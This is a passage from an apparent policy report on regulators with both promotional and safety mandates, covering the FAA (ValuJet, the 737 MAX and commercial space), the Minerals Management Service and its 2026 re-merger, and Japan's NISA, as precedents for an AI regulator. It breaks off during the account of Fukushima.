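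After the crash, Peña and the FAA's administrator, David Hinson, insisted publicly that ValuJet was safe. Hinson told a Senate committee on May 14 that an airline the FAA calls safe is safe, and that "there is no grey area". The next day he ordered an intensive 30-day investigation of ValuJet. On June 17 the FAA grounded the airline for "serious deficiencies" in its maintenance program. Inspectors had found that its planes repeatedly flew with broken or badly installed equipment, according to Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996).

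Peña had spent years presenting low-fare airlines as one of his department's achievements, so he had an obvious reason to defend one before the investigation was finished. Officials may also have wanted to avoid a panic. Hinson had once run a low-cost start-up, Midway Airlines, and some people in Washington wondered whether he had gone out of his way to help newcomers. If he did so out of personal sympathy, changing the statute would do little to prevent it.

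A shortage of staff partly explains the FAA's inadequate oversight of ValuJet. The agency had about 2,500 inspectors for all airlines and had announced no plan to hire more as the number of carriers grew. David Harper, its principal inspector of ValuJet's maintenance, admitted that "we simply needed to do more", and John Goglia, who led the NTSB's investigation, criticized the FAA for not providing the resources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety Official Assails Inadequate FAA Oversight of ValuJet Before Crash* (1996). The agency was also slow to adapt. Peña and Hinson described airlines' reliance on outside maintenance contractors as a "new" problem, but an FAA official had told Congress the same thing in 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Outside Contractor Issue* (1996).

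But inspectors had found serious problems at ValuJet despite the shortage, and their superiors still vouched for the airline. Three days after the crash, Schiavo announced an investigation into claims that inspectors had been pressured to soften their reports. If true, those claims would be the best evidence that promotion corrupted oversight of ValuJet, but the announcement did not establish that they were true.

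### The 1996 amendment

The day after the grounding, Peña asked Congress to give the FAA "a single primary mission: safety". In October Congress passed the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, which has a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate". The left-hand wording below is from 1994, when Congress lightly reworded the 1958 provisions as it reorganized the transportation laws.

| Subject | Before October 1996 | After |
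|---|---|---|
| Priorities | No ranking | "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| How to regulate | In a way that "best promotes its development and safety" | In a way that "best promotes safety" |
| What else is in the public interest | "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" | "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology" |
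| What the administrator must encourage | The development of "civil aeronautics and air commerce" | The development of "civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce" |

The new first item matters because an FAA engineer who wants to delay an aircraft can now cite a line in the statute that ranks safety above everything else. The other edits did less. Congress removed "promoting" from the list of things in the public interest but kept "encouraging and developing", so the FAA can probably still do anything for an airline that it could do under the old wording. Congress also added new technology to the things the agency should encourage.

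The House bill would have gone further by also removing the promotional language from the separate duty in the last row of the table. The Senate preferred to keep that duty and add safety to it, and the Senate's version became law. Martha Lunken, a former FAA inspector, writes in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* that Congress removed the language about "promoting" aviation and emphasized safety instead. This common summary leaves out the duty that Congress kept. The title of that section of the U.S. Code, *49 USC 40104*, still begins with "Promotion of civil aeronautics", and the section now also requires the administrator to encourage construction that expands congested airports.

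House and Senate negotiators explained the compromise in a conference report, the House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996). They meant the provision to address "any public perceptions that might exist" that promoting air commerce could conflict with regulating its safety, and did not intend it to require any changes in the FAA's "current organization or functions". Schiavo, the agency's best-known critic, who had left office that July, seems to have agreed with them on this point, since she held that the change was one of terminology.

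The managers' position had some basis. Bud Shuster, who chaired the committee responsible for aviation, noted at a House hearing that the United States had half the world's air traffic and 8 percent of the deaths. Someone who thinks the agency works well has good reason to leave it alone and reassure the public. But a law passed for that purpose shouldn't get credit for eliminating the dual mandate. The Christian Science Monitor reported at the time that Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand had already split these functions, and that analysts thought the FAA would need to change its culture as well as its written mandate.

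The act also left the FAA inside the Transportation Department, and the secretary kept the power to block its most expensive rules. Peña's campaign for low fares had been a department policy as much as an FAA one, so a future secretary could run a similar campaign without changing the FAA's statute.

Another section of the act bars the FAA from disclosing safety information that companies volunteer if the administrator finds that disclosure would discourage companies from providing it, that the information helps the FAA do its safety work, and that withholding it is consistent with that work. The FAA gets more reports this way, but outsiders are less able to check what it does with them, which is a reasonable trade if outsiders trust the agency.

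### The 737 MAX

The amendment had been in force for more than two decades when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 off Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

The MAX was a new version of a plane that Boeing had sold since the 1960s. Its engines were larger and mounted farther forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose pointed steeply upward. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights, a false reading activated MCAS repeatedly, and the crews lost control.

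The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, and the law allows it to delegate the work to private individuals. For decades it mostly appointed these people one by one, and they reported to the FAA. Under the Organization Designation Authorization program, which the FAA adopted in 2005, a manufacturer sets up its own unit and picks and manages the members, while the FAA oversees the unit. A Boeing engineer can then decide, on the government's behalf, whether Boeing's design meets the government's rules. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing and by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91.

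Boeing told the FAA about MCAS but described a modest system that would work only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far each time it activated. Some FAA test pilots knew of the change. But according to the inspector general, key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials responsible for pilot training, who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

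The Democratic majority of the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, and the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In 2013, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an extension of an older function, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training. One of the employees acting for the FAA agreed to that description.

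The committee also described FAA managers who sided with Boeing against their own specialists. The specialists had wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables against debris from a broken engine, and had separately objected to a change in the 787's lightning protection. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

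### Delegation, expertise or promotion

Much of this could have happened at an agency with no promotional mission. The FAA could not evaluate a danger it didn't know about, and Boeing had commercial reasons for keeping quiet. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had too little awareness of MCAS and too few experienced staff to judge whether delegation was working. Foreign regulators, which had no duty to help Boeing, also approved the MAX before the crashes, largely because they relied on the FAA's work. Missing information explains those approvals better than the FAA's mandate does.

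Delegation also has defenders. A committee appointed by Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its established process and that the system of delegation was sound. The committee doubted that more direct FAA involvement would have produced a safer aircraft. Most specialists in aircraft design work for companies that design aircraft, so a government that refused their help would need either thousands of new engineers or much more time to certify each design.

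A lack of expertise doesn't explain why managers overruled their own experts, why the FAA let the MAX keep flying after estimating the risk of further crashes, or why it grounded the plane only after most other major regulators had. (The FAA said it was waiting for data linking the two accidents, which it received the day it acted.) These decisions look like deference to Boeing, but regulatory capture or habit can cause deference as easily as a promotional mission can.

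Delegation may also have been a way to promote the industry. On October 5, 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, Donald Trump signed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate certification more fully to manufacturers. Its supporters wanted faster certification so that American companies could compete abroad. Congress had removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's list of public interests in 1996, but it could still promote the industry by telling the FAA how to regulate.

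The MAX case is therefore better evidence about the 1996 amendment than about the original mandate. Declaring safety the highest priority did not give the FAA the missing safety data or stop its managers from overruling its engineers. It is unclear whether an FAA with no promotional duty would have done better, because the amendment left some of that duty in place. The case is relevant to proposals to give an AI regulator a safety-first purpose clause.

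### Reform after the MAX

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which mostly dealt with the FAA's access to information and its control over delegated work. A manufacturer seeking approval for a large airliner must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It must also report later design changes and any new safety-critical information it discovers. Companies that knowingly fail to comply face civil penalties. The act also gave the FAA a say in which employees may serve in a manufacturer's delegated unit and prohibited interference with their work. These rules address the MCAS failure much more directly than another statement of the FAA's priorities would have, but the FAA still has to understand what companies disclose.

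In January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The FAA limited Boeing's MAX production to 38 planes a month and sent more inspectors into its factories. Michael Whitaker, then the FAA's administrator, told senators that the agency had been "too hands off" before the accident and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. In June 2025 the NTSB listed the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause.

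By the autumn of 2025 the FAA was easing its restrictions on Boeing while still finding violations. In September it proposed $3.1 million in fines against the company for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the company's delegated unit to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, although the member had determined that the plane did not meet standards. The same month, the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue final safety certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternating weeks with government inspectors. In October it raised the limit on MAX production to 42 a month.

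The two decisions are compatible if Boeing's factories had improved, and alternating weeks lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own. But the alleged pressure on the unit member came more than two years after Congress outlawed it, and fines of this size are unlikely to worry a company that sells each MAX for tens of millions of dollars.

### The space office

The FAA's Office of Commercial Space Transportation is still explicitly required to both promote and regulate its industry. The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 made the Transportation Department responsible for licensing private rocket launches, and the department moved the office into the FAA in 1995. In 1996, the Senate's version of the FAA bill included amendments to the space launch act, but negotiators dropped them, so the final law, which purported to eliminate the FAA's dual mandate, did not change the space office's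 mandate.

Under the current statute, the secretary of transportation must "encourage, facilitate, and promote" commercial launches and reentries by private companies. The secretary must also license them and protect public health and safety. The space office handles both promotion and regulation on the secretary's behalf. Congress has barred the FAA until 2028 from writing most rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft, except in response to deaths, serious injuries or events that nearly caused them. Passengers sign a consent form and fly at their own risk, so the office concentrates on protecting everyone else.

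In 1984 the case for promotion resembled the AEC's in 1954, since there was hardly any private launch industry to regulate. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found no evidence that the office's promotional work had interfered with safety, but it warned that conflicts could arise as the industry grew. The industry has since grown, with 148 FAA-licensed launches and reentries in fiscal 2024. No licensed launch had killed or seriously injured a member of the public by then, which is a good record but a short one for judging the risk of rare disasters.

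The office's enforcement record is mixed. In December 2020 SpaceX launched a prototype of its Starship rocket after the FAA refused to waive a limit on public risk. The FAA made the company investigate and delayed its next test, but did not fine it. In September 2024 the FAA proposed fines of $633,009 over two other SpaceX launches, and Elon Musk, the company's head, threatened to sue the agency for overreach. The proposed fines suggest that an office with a promotional mission can penalize its most important client, although SpaceX could easily afford the amount.

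In August 2025 Trump issued an order, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry*, to increase the pace of commercial launches. It directed the transportation secretary to speed up or eliminate environmental reviews for launch licenses and to reconsider the main launch safety rules. It also created a post in the secretary's office to advise on innovation and deregulation in commercial space transportation. An FAA official who holds up a launch over a safety concern now has to justify the delay to a department that must encourage more launches under both its statute and the president's order.

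## The Minerals Management Service, broken up in 2011 and partly reunited in 2026

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the Interior Department, was an important source of money for the government, unlike the AEC and the FAA. It collected about $13 billion a year, mostly from oil and gas companies, and it also had to make sure that companies drilled safely offshore. After a rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, Interior divided the bureau into three parts, and in 2026 it reunited two of them.

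### Leasing, safety and royalties

The federal government controls the seabed beyond the first few miles from shore. Companies that want to drill there buy a lease at auction and pay a royalty, a share of the value of the oil or gas they produce. MMS ran the auctions, collected the royalties, approved drilling plans and inspected rigs and platforms. Carrigan's *Reform in Real Time* puts the agency's staff at roughly 1,600.

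James Watt, Ronald Reagan's first interior secretary, created MMS by order in January 1982. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* says he did so after a commission found that the Geological Survey could not manage royalties effectively. Watt soon gave MMS two more jobs, offshore leasing and offshore safety, which had belonged to different agencies. The promotional mission came from Congress, which had called in 1978 for the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore resources.

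Raising revenue means charging companies as much as they will pay and auditing them, which can conflict with promoting the industry. To encourage drilling, a government may charge less, as Congress did in 1995 when it waived royalties on many new deepwater leases. In 1998 and 1999, MMS staff mistakenly left out of new leases a clause that would have restored royalties once oil prices rose, which cost the Treasury at least a billion dollars. But both promotion and revenue collection depend on continued oil production, so both give an agency a reason to object when an inspector shuts down a platform.

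According to the Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010), MMS had collected more than $210 billion since 1982 for the Treasury, states, counties and tribes. The agency brought in about 95 percent of everything the department collected. Because MMS's employees did not keep this money, pressure to protect it probably came less from them than from politicians who had grown used to spending it.

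### Warnings before 2010

The most notorious warnings about MMS concerned a royalty office near Denver. Under the royalty-in-kind program, companies could pay the government in oil or gas, which MMS employees then sold. In September 2008 Interior's inspector general, Earl Devaney, described "a culture of ethical failure" in the program. He reported that nearly a third of its staff had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies, and that some had used drugs or had sex with people from the industry.

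*Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service* (Hogue, 2010) distinguishes personal conflicts of interest like these from conflicts between an agency's missions. Employees of an agency with no promotional mission can also accept golf outings, and the employees who sold oil in Colorado did not inspect rigs in the Gulf. Ken Salazar, who became interior secretary in 2009, responded to the scandal with new ethics rules and announced that September that the program would end.

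The Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned in 2008 that MMS relied too much on companies' own figures when it checked their royalty payments. MMS had an unusually good reason to verify these figures, because the government lost money on every barrel a company failed to report. An agency that gains nothing by catching an inaccurate report may well check even less.

The evidence about safety was more limited but more relevant to what followed. In March 2010 the inspector general's office finished an investigation of MMS's district office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, where inspectors had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies they inspected. One inspector visited a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job with the company, and reported no violations.

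The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) draws on the agency's internal documents. About six years before the explosion, a consultant warned MMS that blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency, might not work in deep water. MMS required no changes. It also accepted a BP oil-spill plan that did not discuss how to stop a deepwater blowout and that listed walruses among the marine mammals of the Gulf of Mexico. Walruses do not live there, so MMS probably did not read the plan carefully.

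MMS may simply have had too few people to read carefully. In 2010 it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 production facilities in the Gulf. The law required a scheduled inspection of every facility each year, plus unannounced visits, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program* (2021). With more than 50 facilities each, inspectors could most easily meet that requirement by keeping visits short.

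### The Deepwater Horizon disaster

On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired from Transocean, was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo, 49 miles off Louisiana. Halliburton had pumped cement into the well to seal it, but the seal failed. The crew misread a pressure test that should have alerted them, and gas rose to the rig and exploded. The blowout preventer did not close off the well. Eleven workers died, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil flowed out before BP capped the well in July. (In 2015 a federal judge put the amount that entered the Gulf lower, at 3.19 million barrels.)

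Barack Obama appointed a seven-member national commission to investigate the Deepwater Horizon spill. In January 2011 the Oil Spill Commission traced the immediate causes to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also concluded that combining several missions in MMS had confused the agency's goals and made the agency easier for outsiders to influence. Politicians who wanted lease revenue and companies that wanted faster permits often pushed MMS to put development ahead of safety.

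In one of the commission's two main examples, MMS had tried under several administrations to require each company to run a documented safety management system that also covered its contractors. The industry objected, and MMS did not adopt the requirement until September 2010.

MMS had also proposed to collect more data on offshore incidents to spot dangerous trends. Companies complained about the cost and possible overlap with Coast Guard reporting. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews new regulations for the president, agreed about the cost, and the proposal failed. Companies therefore had no legal duty to track or report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies weren't reporting many of their injuries.

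The abandoned proposal is the part of MMS's history that most resembles AI reporting. It also counts against blaming the combined mandate, because MMS wanted the data and the president's budget office blocked the effort to get it. A separate safety agency would have needed the same office's approval.

MMS's handling of the Macondo well is harder to interpret. Four days before the explosion, BP asked to set a cement plug unusually deep in the well, and an MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes. No MMS rule required the pressure test that the crew misread, or explained how to conduct it. An agency might behave this way because it wants wells finished quickly or because it has too few engineers. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chair, blamed both when he said regulators lacked "the capacity and will to demand world class safety standards", according to the University of Alaska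 Anchorage's *Oil Spill Commission cites avoidable 'management failure' as Macondo blowout cause* (2011).

### Order 3299 and the breakup

On May 19, 2010, three days before Obama announced the commission's creation, Salazar signed Secretarial Order 3299, which divided MMS's "three distinct and conflicting missions" among three new bodies.

The split took more than 16 months. In June 2010, Interior renamed MMS the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), with Michael Bromwich as director. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over royalties on October 1, 2010. Interior completed the split on October 1, 2011, when the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety rules, drilling permits and inspections (Interior Department, 2011).

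| Period | Offshore leasing | Offshore safety | Royalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1982 | Bureau of Land Management | Geological Survey | Geological Survey |
| 1982 to June 2010 | MMS | MMS | MMS |
| June to September 2010 | BOEMRE | BOEMRE | BOEMRE |
| October 2010 to September 2011 | BOEMRE | BOEMRE | Revenue office |
| October 2011 to July 2026 | BOEM | BSEE | Revenue office |
| Since July 2026 | Marine Minerals Administration | Marine Minerals Administration | Revenue office |

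BOEM and BSEE both reported to the assistant secretary for land and minerals management, while the revenue office reported to a different assistant secretary. Interior had therefore separated drilling from revenue more than from safety. All three offices remained within the department, under the secretary.

The commission considered the split a significant improvement, but doubted that it would protect safety officials from pressure to increase production and revenue. It recommended an independent safety agency within Interior, led by a director serving a fixed term. Britain had gone further after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, moving responsibility for offshore safety from its energy department to the national workplace safety regulator.

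Congress came close to writing the division into law. On July 30, 2010, the House passed a bill that would have abolished MMS and created three separate units. In the Senate, Republican leader Mitch McConnell and Democratic leader Harry Reid each introduced a bill directing the secretary to separate the functions.

The House bill was originally meant to do nearly the opposite. According to Hogue, Nick Rahall, who introduced it in September 2009, wanted to combine most of MMS with the onshore oil and gas program in a single office because he thought it inefficient for one agency to issue leases and another to collect the money. That argument evidently lost its appeal soon after the disaster. None of the bills became law, so the separation still depended on Salazar's order.

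### The safety bureau on its own

Several of the strictest new rules came out before BSEE existed. In the autumn of 2010, BOEMRE tightened the standards for well design, cementing and blowout preventers, and finally required safety management systems. The disaster had made it politically dangerous to be lenient, and that was apparently enough to get the rules through while one bureau still handled both leasing and safety.

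Auditors often criticized BSEE in later years. In 2016 the GAO found that BSEE's restructuring had made little progress on long-standing weaknesses in investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement. The bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the spill. In 2021 the GAO found that BSEE lacked a robust way to check about 8,600 miles of active offshore pipelines, and in 2024 that it did not effectively enforce deadlines for plugging old wells and removing platforms.

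These failures are more typical of a weak agency than of one with divided loyalties. They show that an agency can stop selling leases and still be slow and ineffective.

The new bureau didn't keep safety rules stable either. BSEE issued a stricter rule on controlling wells in 2016, loosened it in 2019 under Donald Trump, and tightened parts of it again in 2023 under Joe Biden. The president chose the interior secretary, who chose BSEE's director.

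### Carrigan's objection and the reply

Christopher Carrigan, who also co-wrote *Structuring Regulators*, doubts that the combined mandate caused the disaster. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book on regulatory capture, he argues that MMS did largely what elected officials and the public wanted. Before 2010, large spills were rare and gasoline was expensive, so people cared more about production than about the risk of a spill. In *Reform in Real Time*, he links the breakup to public and political attitudes after the spill.

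Carrigan also stresses that MMS already kept royalty collection and offshore work in separate divisions. The 2008 scandal occurred in the royalty division, so it is weak evidence of how MMS regulated rigs. If he is right, Salazar's reorganization met a demand for visible action but left the political pressure for production in place. Carrigan does find, in statistics across agencies, that regulators with several jobs tend to perform worse, so he isn't defending combined mandates in general.

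The separate divisions support only part of his case. Royalty collectors and inspectors worked in different divisions, but leasing and safety shared one, and the commission saw the trade-off between development and protection as the core of the problem. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) also says that regulatory failures made the disaster possible, and criticizes MMS for not restraining BP.

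Public demand for oil doesn't explain everything either. MMS first raised the idea of safety management systems in the early 1990s, when oil was cheap, and still had no rule requiring them when the rig exploded. Politicians can also influence a regulator through its mandate. Members of Congress can press any agency to hurry, but an agency that must hold lease sales has a harder time justifying a refusal.

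The commission's evidence that conflicting goals weakened MMS is fairly persuasive. It is much less certain that a bureau with only a safety mission would have prevented the blowout. It might have adopted the safety management rule years earlier, but it would still have depended on BP and its contractors to run the pressure test properly.

### The merger of 2026

On April 3, 2026, Interior announced that it would combine BOEM and BSEE into a new bureau, the Marine Minerals Administration. It also included the merger in its 2027 budget request, as Mondaq's *Coming Full Circle* reports. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the merger order on July 10. The merger took legal effect immediately, but the new bureau's director has nine months to decide how it will work, and the old bureaus' staff can keep using their existing powers until then.

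Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, argues in Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* that having two agencies administer the same statute can lead to inconsistent decisions and slow approvals. He has a point, because a company needed BOEM to approve its exploration plan and BSEE to issue its drilling permit.

Burgum also wanted to eliminate duplicate executives, computer systems and support staff. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, notes that the two bureaus already shared office locations. Interior now oversees nearly 1,300 offshore structures, less than half the number of facilities MMS inspected in the Gulf in 2010, which makes it harder to justify two sets of managers. But two bureaus can share a payroll system without sharing a director, so administrative savings are a weaker argument for the merger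 than Milito's.

In the order, Burgum accepted that regulating drilling might conflict with collecting revenue from it, and he left the revenue office separate. He treated the conflict between leasing and safety as merely "perceived", and argued that reviews of the disaster had blamed companies rather than MMS's structure. This reading is selective, because the commission blamed the companies for the blowout but also blamed MMS's mixed missions for poor oversight, and it was particularly concerned about combining leasing with safety, as Burgum has now done again.

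Critics called the merger a retreat from the lessons of 2010. On July 8, two days before Burgum signed the order, Senator Martin Heinrich and Representative Jared Huffman, the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee Interior, asked the GAO to investigate. Their letter warned that Interior might be "collapsing the firewall between resource development and independent safety oversight", according to Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*. Senator Alex Padilla and Representative Luz Rivas also signed it. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that former investigators of the old regulatory system also warned of trouble for safety and environmental oversight.

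The NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* objects that the merger abandons a separation the commission recommended. Its chronology is slightly wrong, because Salazar ordered the split before the commission existed. The commission wanted a stronger separation than the one Burgum ended.

Burgum could end the separation without a vote in Congress because Salazar had created it without one. Watt had set up MMS the same way in 1982. An interior secretary can reorganize quickly by order, which was useful while oil was pouring into the Gulf, but a successor can reverse the order just as quickly. Burgum signed his order a little over three months after announcing the plan. A president could not merge the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with the Energy Department unless Congress changed the law.

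The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) cites the creation of the Mine Safety and Health Administration as a precedent for separating safety from resource development. In 1973 an interior secretary issued an order removing mine safety from the Bureau of Mines, which also worked to develop the mining industry. In 1977 Congress moved the safety agency to the Labor Department by statute, and it is still there. An interior secretary's order also separated offshore safety from resource development, but Congress never passed a statute to do the same.

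### Since July 2026

The merged bureau has plenty of promotional work. A 2025 budget law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet over the coming decades (Schuler 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). A week after the merger, the bureau published a proposed notice for its first sale of leases for critical minerals on the seabed. Burgum's order requires a report by July 2027 on improvements to safety and inspections, but Congress has set no schedule for safety comparable to the one for lease sales.

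In August the bureau proposed to loosen a 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The proposal would revise the requirements for relief rigs and containment equipment and drop a separate planning document, among other changes, according to gCaptain's *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. Interior says the changes give companies flexibility while preserving safeguards. Joseph Gordon of Oceana, an environmental group, called the combination of weaker standards and expanded drilling "a recipe for catastrophe" in Common Dreams' *'Recipe for Catastrophe'*.

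The proposal is weak evidence against the merger, because BOEM and BSEE jointly proposed to loosen the same rule in December 2020, when they were separate. Trump was president both times. A disagreement between the bureau's leasing and safety staff would be a better test, but outsiders will now find one harder to see because both staffs answer to the same director.

The bureau's first acting director, Matt Giacona, had worked for Milito's trade association. In late August, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported that Giacona would leave at the start of September for Halliburton, one of the three companies the commission had blamed for the Macondo blowout. By Hogue's distinction, a move like this raises a question of personal conflict of interest, and it could have happened just as easily at a separate safety bureau.

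## Japan's nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

From 2001 to 2012, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had its own staff and director but worked for a minister whose department promoted nuclear power. The American offshore safety bureau was in much the same position after 2011. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a similar place at Commerce, so NISA is the closest precedent for an AI reporting office there.

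### The agency, its staff and its adviser

Until 2001 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) both promoted and regulated commercial nuclear power. In January of that year, in a government-wide reorganization, it became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and its nuclear safety staff moved into the new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA formally belonged to METI's energy agency, which was in charge of expanding nuclear power. The METI minister, rather than NISA's director, had the legal power to license reactors.

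METI moved its career officials to a new post every few years, including posts at NISA. Nobuaki Terasaka, who led NISA at the time of the Fukushima accident, had studied economics and had previously overseen policy on shops and distribution. Officials who expect to return to the ministry have a reason not to annoy their future bosses. They also leave before they know reactors as well as the companies' engineers do, though this problem would be just as bad if they rotated through a ministry that did not promote nuclear power.

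The Nuclear Safety Commission was supposed to provide a second opinion. Japan had separated it from its Atomic Energy Commission in 1978, four years after the United States split up its own. The prime minister appointed its five members with parliament's consent. They checked NISA's licensing reviews, wrote the guides that NISA used to judge reactor designs, and could send recommendations to ministers through the prime minister. But the commission could not license, inspect or punish a company, so it could do little if NISA ignored its advice.

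### The falsified inspection records

Kei Sugaoka had inspected the Fukushima Daiichi plant for a subsidiary of General Electric (GE). In July 2000 he wrote to MITI that the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had falsified inspection records to hide cracks in one of its reactors.

The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), which relies on unnamed sources, dates the informant's letter to July 3 and says it gave his real name and address. MITI asked TEPCO about the problem the next day, and TEPCO replied that it couldn't confirm it. TEPCO's own chronology, *Outline of Related Events*, confirms the date of MITI's call. It says the cracks were in the steam dryer, which removes water from steam on its way to the turbine, while the newspaper placed them in the shroud around the core. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups*, an article by anti-nuclear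 campaigners, also says the dryer, so the newspaper was probably wrong about the location.

On December 25, MITI sent TEPCO its request in writing. According to The Japan Times, the ministry enclosed documents with Sugaoka's signature and records of his conversations with officials that included his name. TEPCO's chronology lists a written request on that date but not the enclosures. Nuke Info Tokyo also reports that the ministry gave TEPCO the name. The evidence for the leak comes from the press and from critics, although the company's dates fit their account. The Japan Times blamed NISA, but NISA did not exist until January, so MITI was responsible if the leak happened as described.

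NISA inherited the case and kept asking TEPCO about it. In June 2001 it suggested that TEPCO ask GE for information. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* cites a source in Japan who said that the ministry itself did not contact GE until November 2001. GE provided far more information than TEPCO did. By May 2002 GE had told TEPCO of 24 more possible cases, and NISA had asked GE for the details. NISA and TEPCO announced 29 suspected cases on August 29, 2002, almost 26 months after Sugaoka's letter. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned.

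NISA said it had needed time to protect the whistleblower and had been unsure whether it had the right to investigate. The first explanation is hard to believe if the ministry had already given TEPCO his name. The second is more plausible, because the falsified records came from companies' voluntary inspections, which the law barely covered. Japan also had no standard for how much cracking was acceptable in a working reactor, so a company that reported a harmless crack risked a long shutdown. In its preliminary findings, NISA said that 6 of the 29 cases might have violated technical requirements and that it saw no problem in 14.

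A regulator with no promotional mission might have been just as unsure of its powers. But the ministry didn't need new powers to call GE, and the accused company could not be expected to give an impartial answer. *TEPCO, Credibility, and the Japanese Crisis* cites a 2002 Yomiuri newspaper report that MITI had conspired with TEPCO to bury the information. The known dates are consistent with that accusation, but also with an office that kept writing letters because it didn't know what else to do.

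The delay did not help nuclear power. TEPCO had to shut down its reactors for new inspections, and by the summer of 2003 the electricity supply in its region was close to failing, according to Hanaoka's *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation*. The government legally required companies to carry out their own inspections and set standards for cracks, but it left NISA inside METI. The 2002 investigation had also missed a great deal. In 2007 TEPCO admitted to nearly 200 falsifications between 1977 and 2002, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*.

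In 2007, a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged NISA to be effectively independent of METI's energy agency. The team suggested that Japanese law could make this independence clearer.

### Supporters at public meetings

At about the same time, NISA was helping to promote nuclear power. The government held public meetings in towns where utilities wanted to burn fuel containing recycled plutonium. In July 2011, Shikoku Electric disclosed that NISA had asked it to bring supporters to one of these meetings in 2006, and Chubu Electric disclosed a similar request for a meeting in 2007. Chubu said NISA had also wanted local people to ask prepared questions, but that Chubu had refused to arrange this. Later that year, an outside panel appointed by METI confirmed that NISA officials had been involved in arranging support at such meetings.

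NISA, the ministry's safety agency, helped fill a hall with supporters, and this is the best evidence that the ministry's promotional mission affected the agency. A lack of staff or expertise can explain why an agency overlooks a cracked steam dryer, but not why it would do this. The episode also shows that a separate office does not guarantee separate work, since NISA's officials took on promotional tasks even though the agency had no promotional mission of its own.

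### The warnings before Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside power. A tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded most of the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. TEPCO's latest official estimate of the highest likely tsunami was 6.1 meters.

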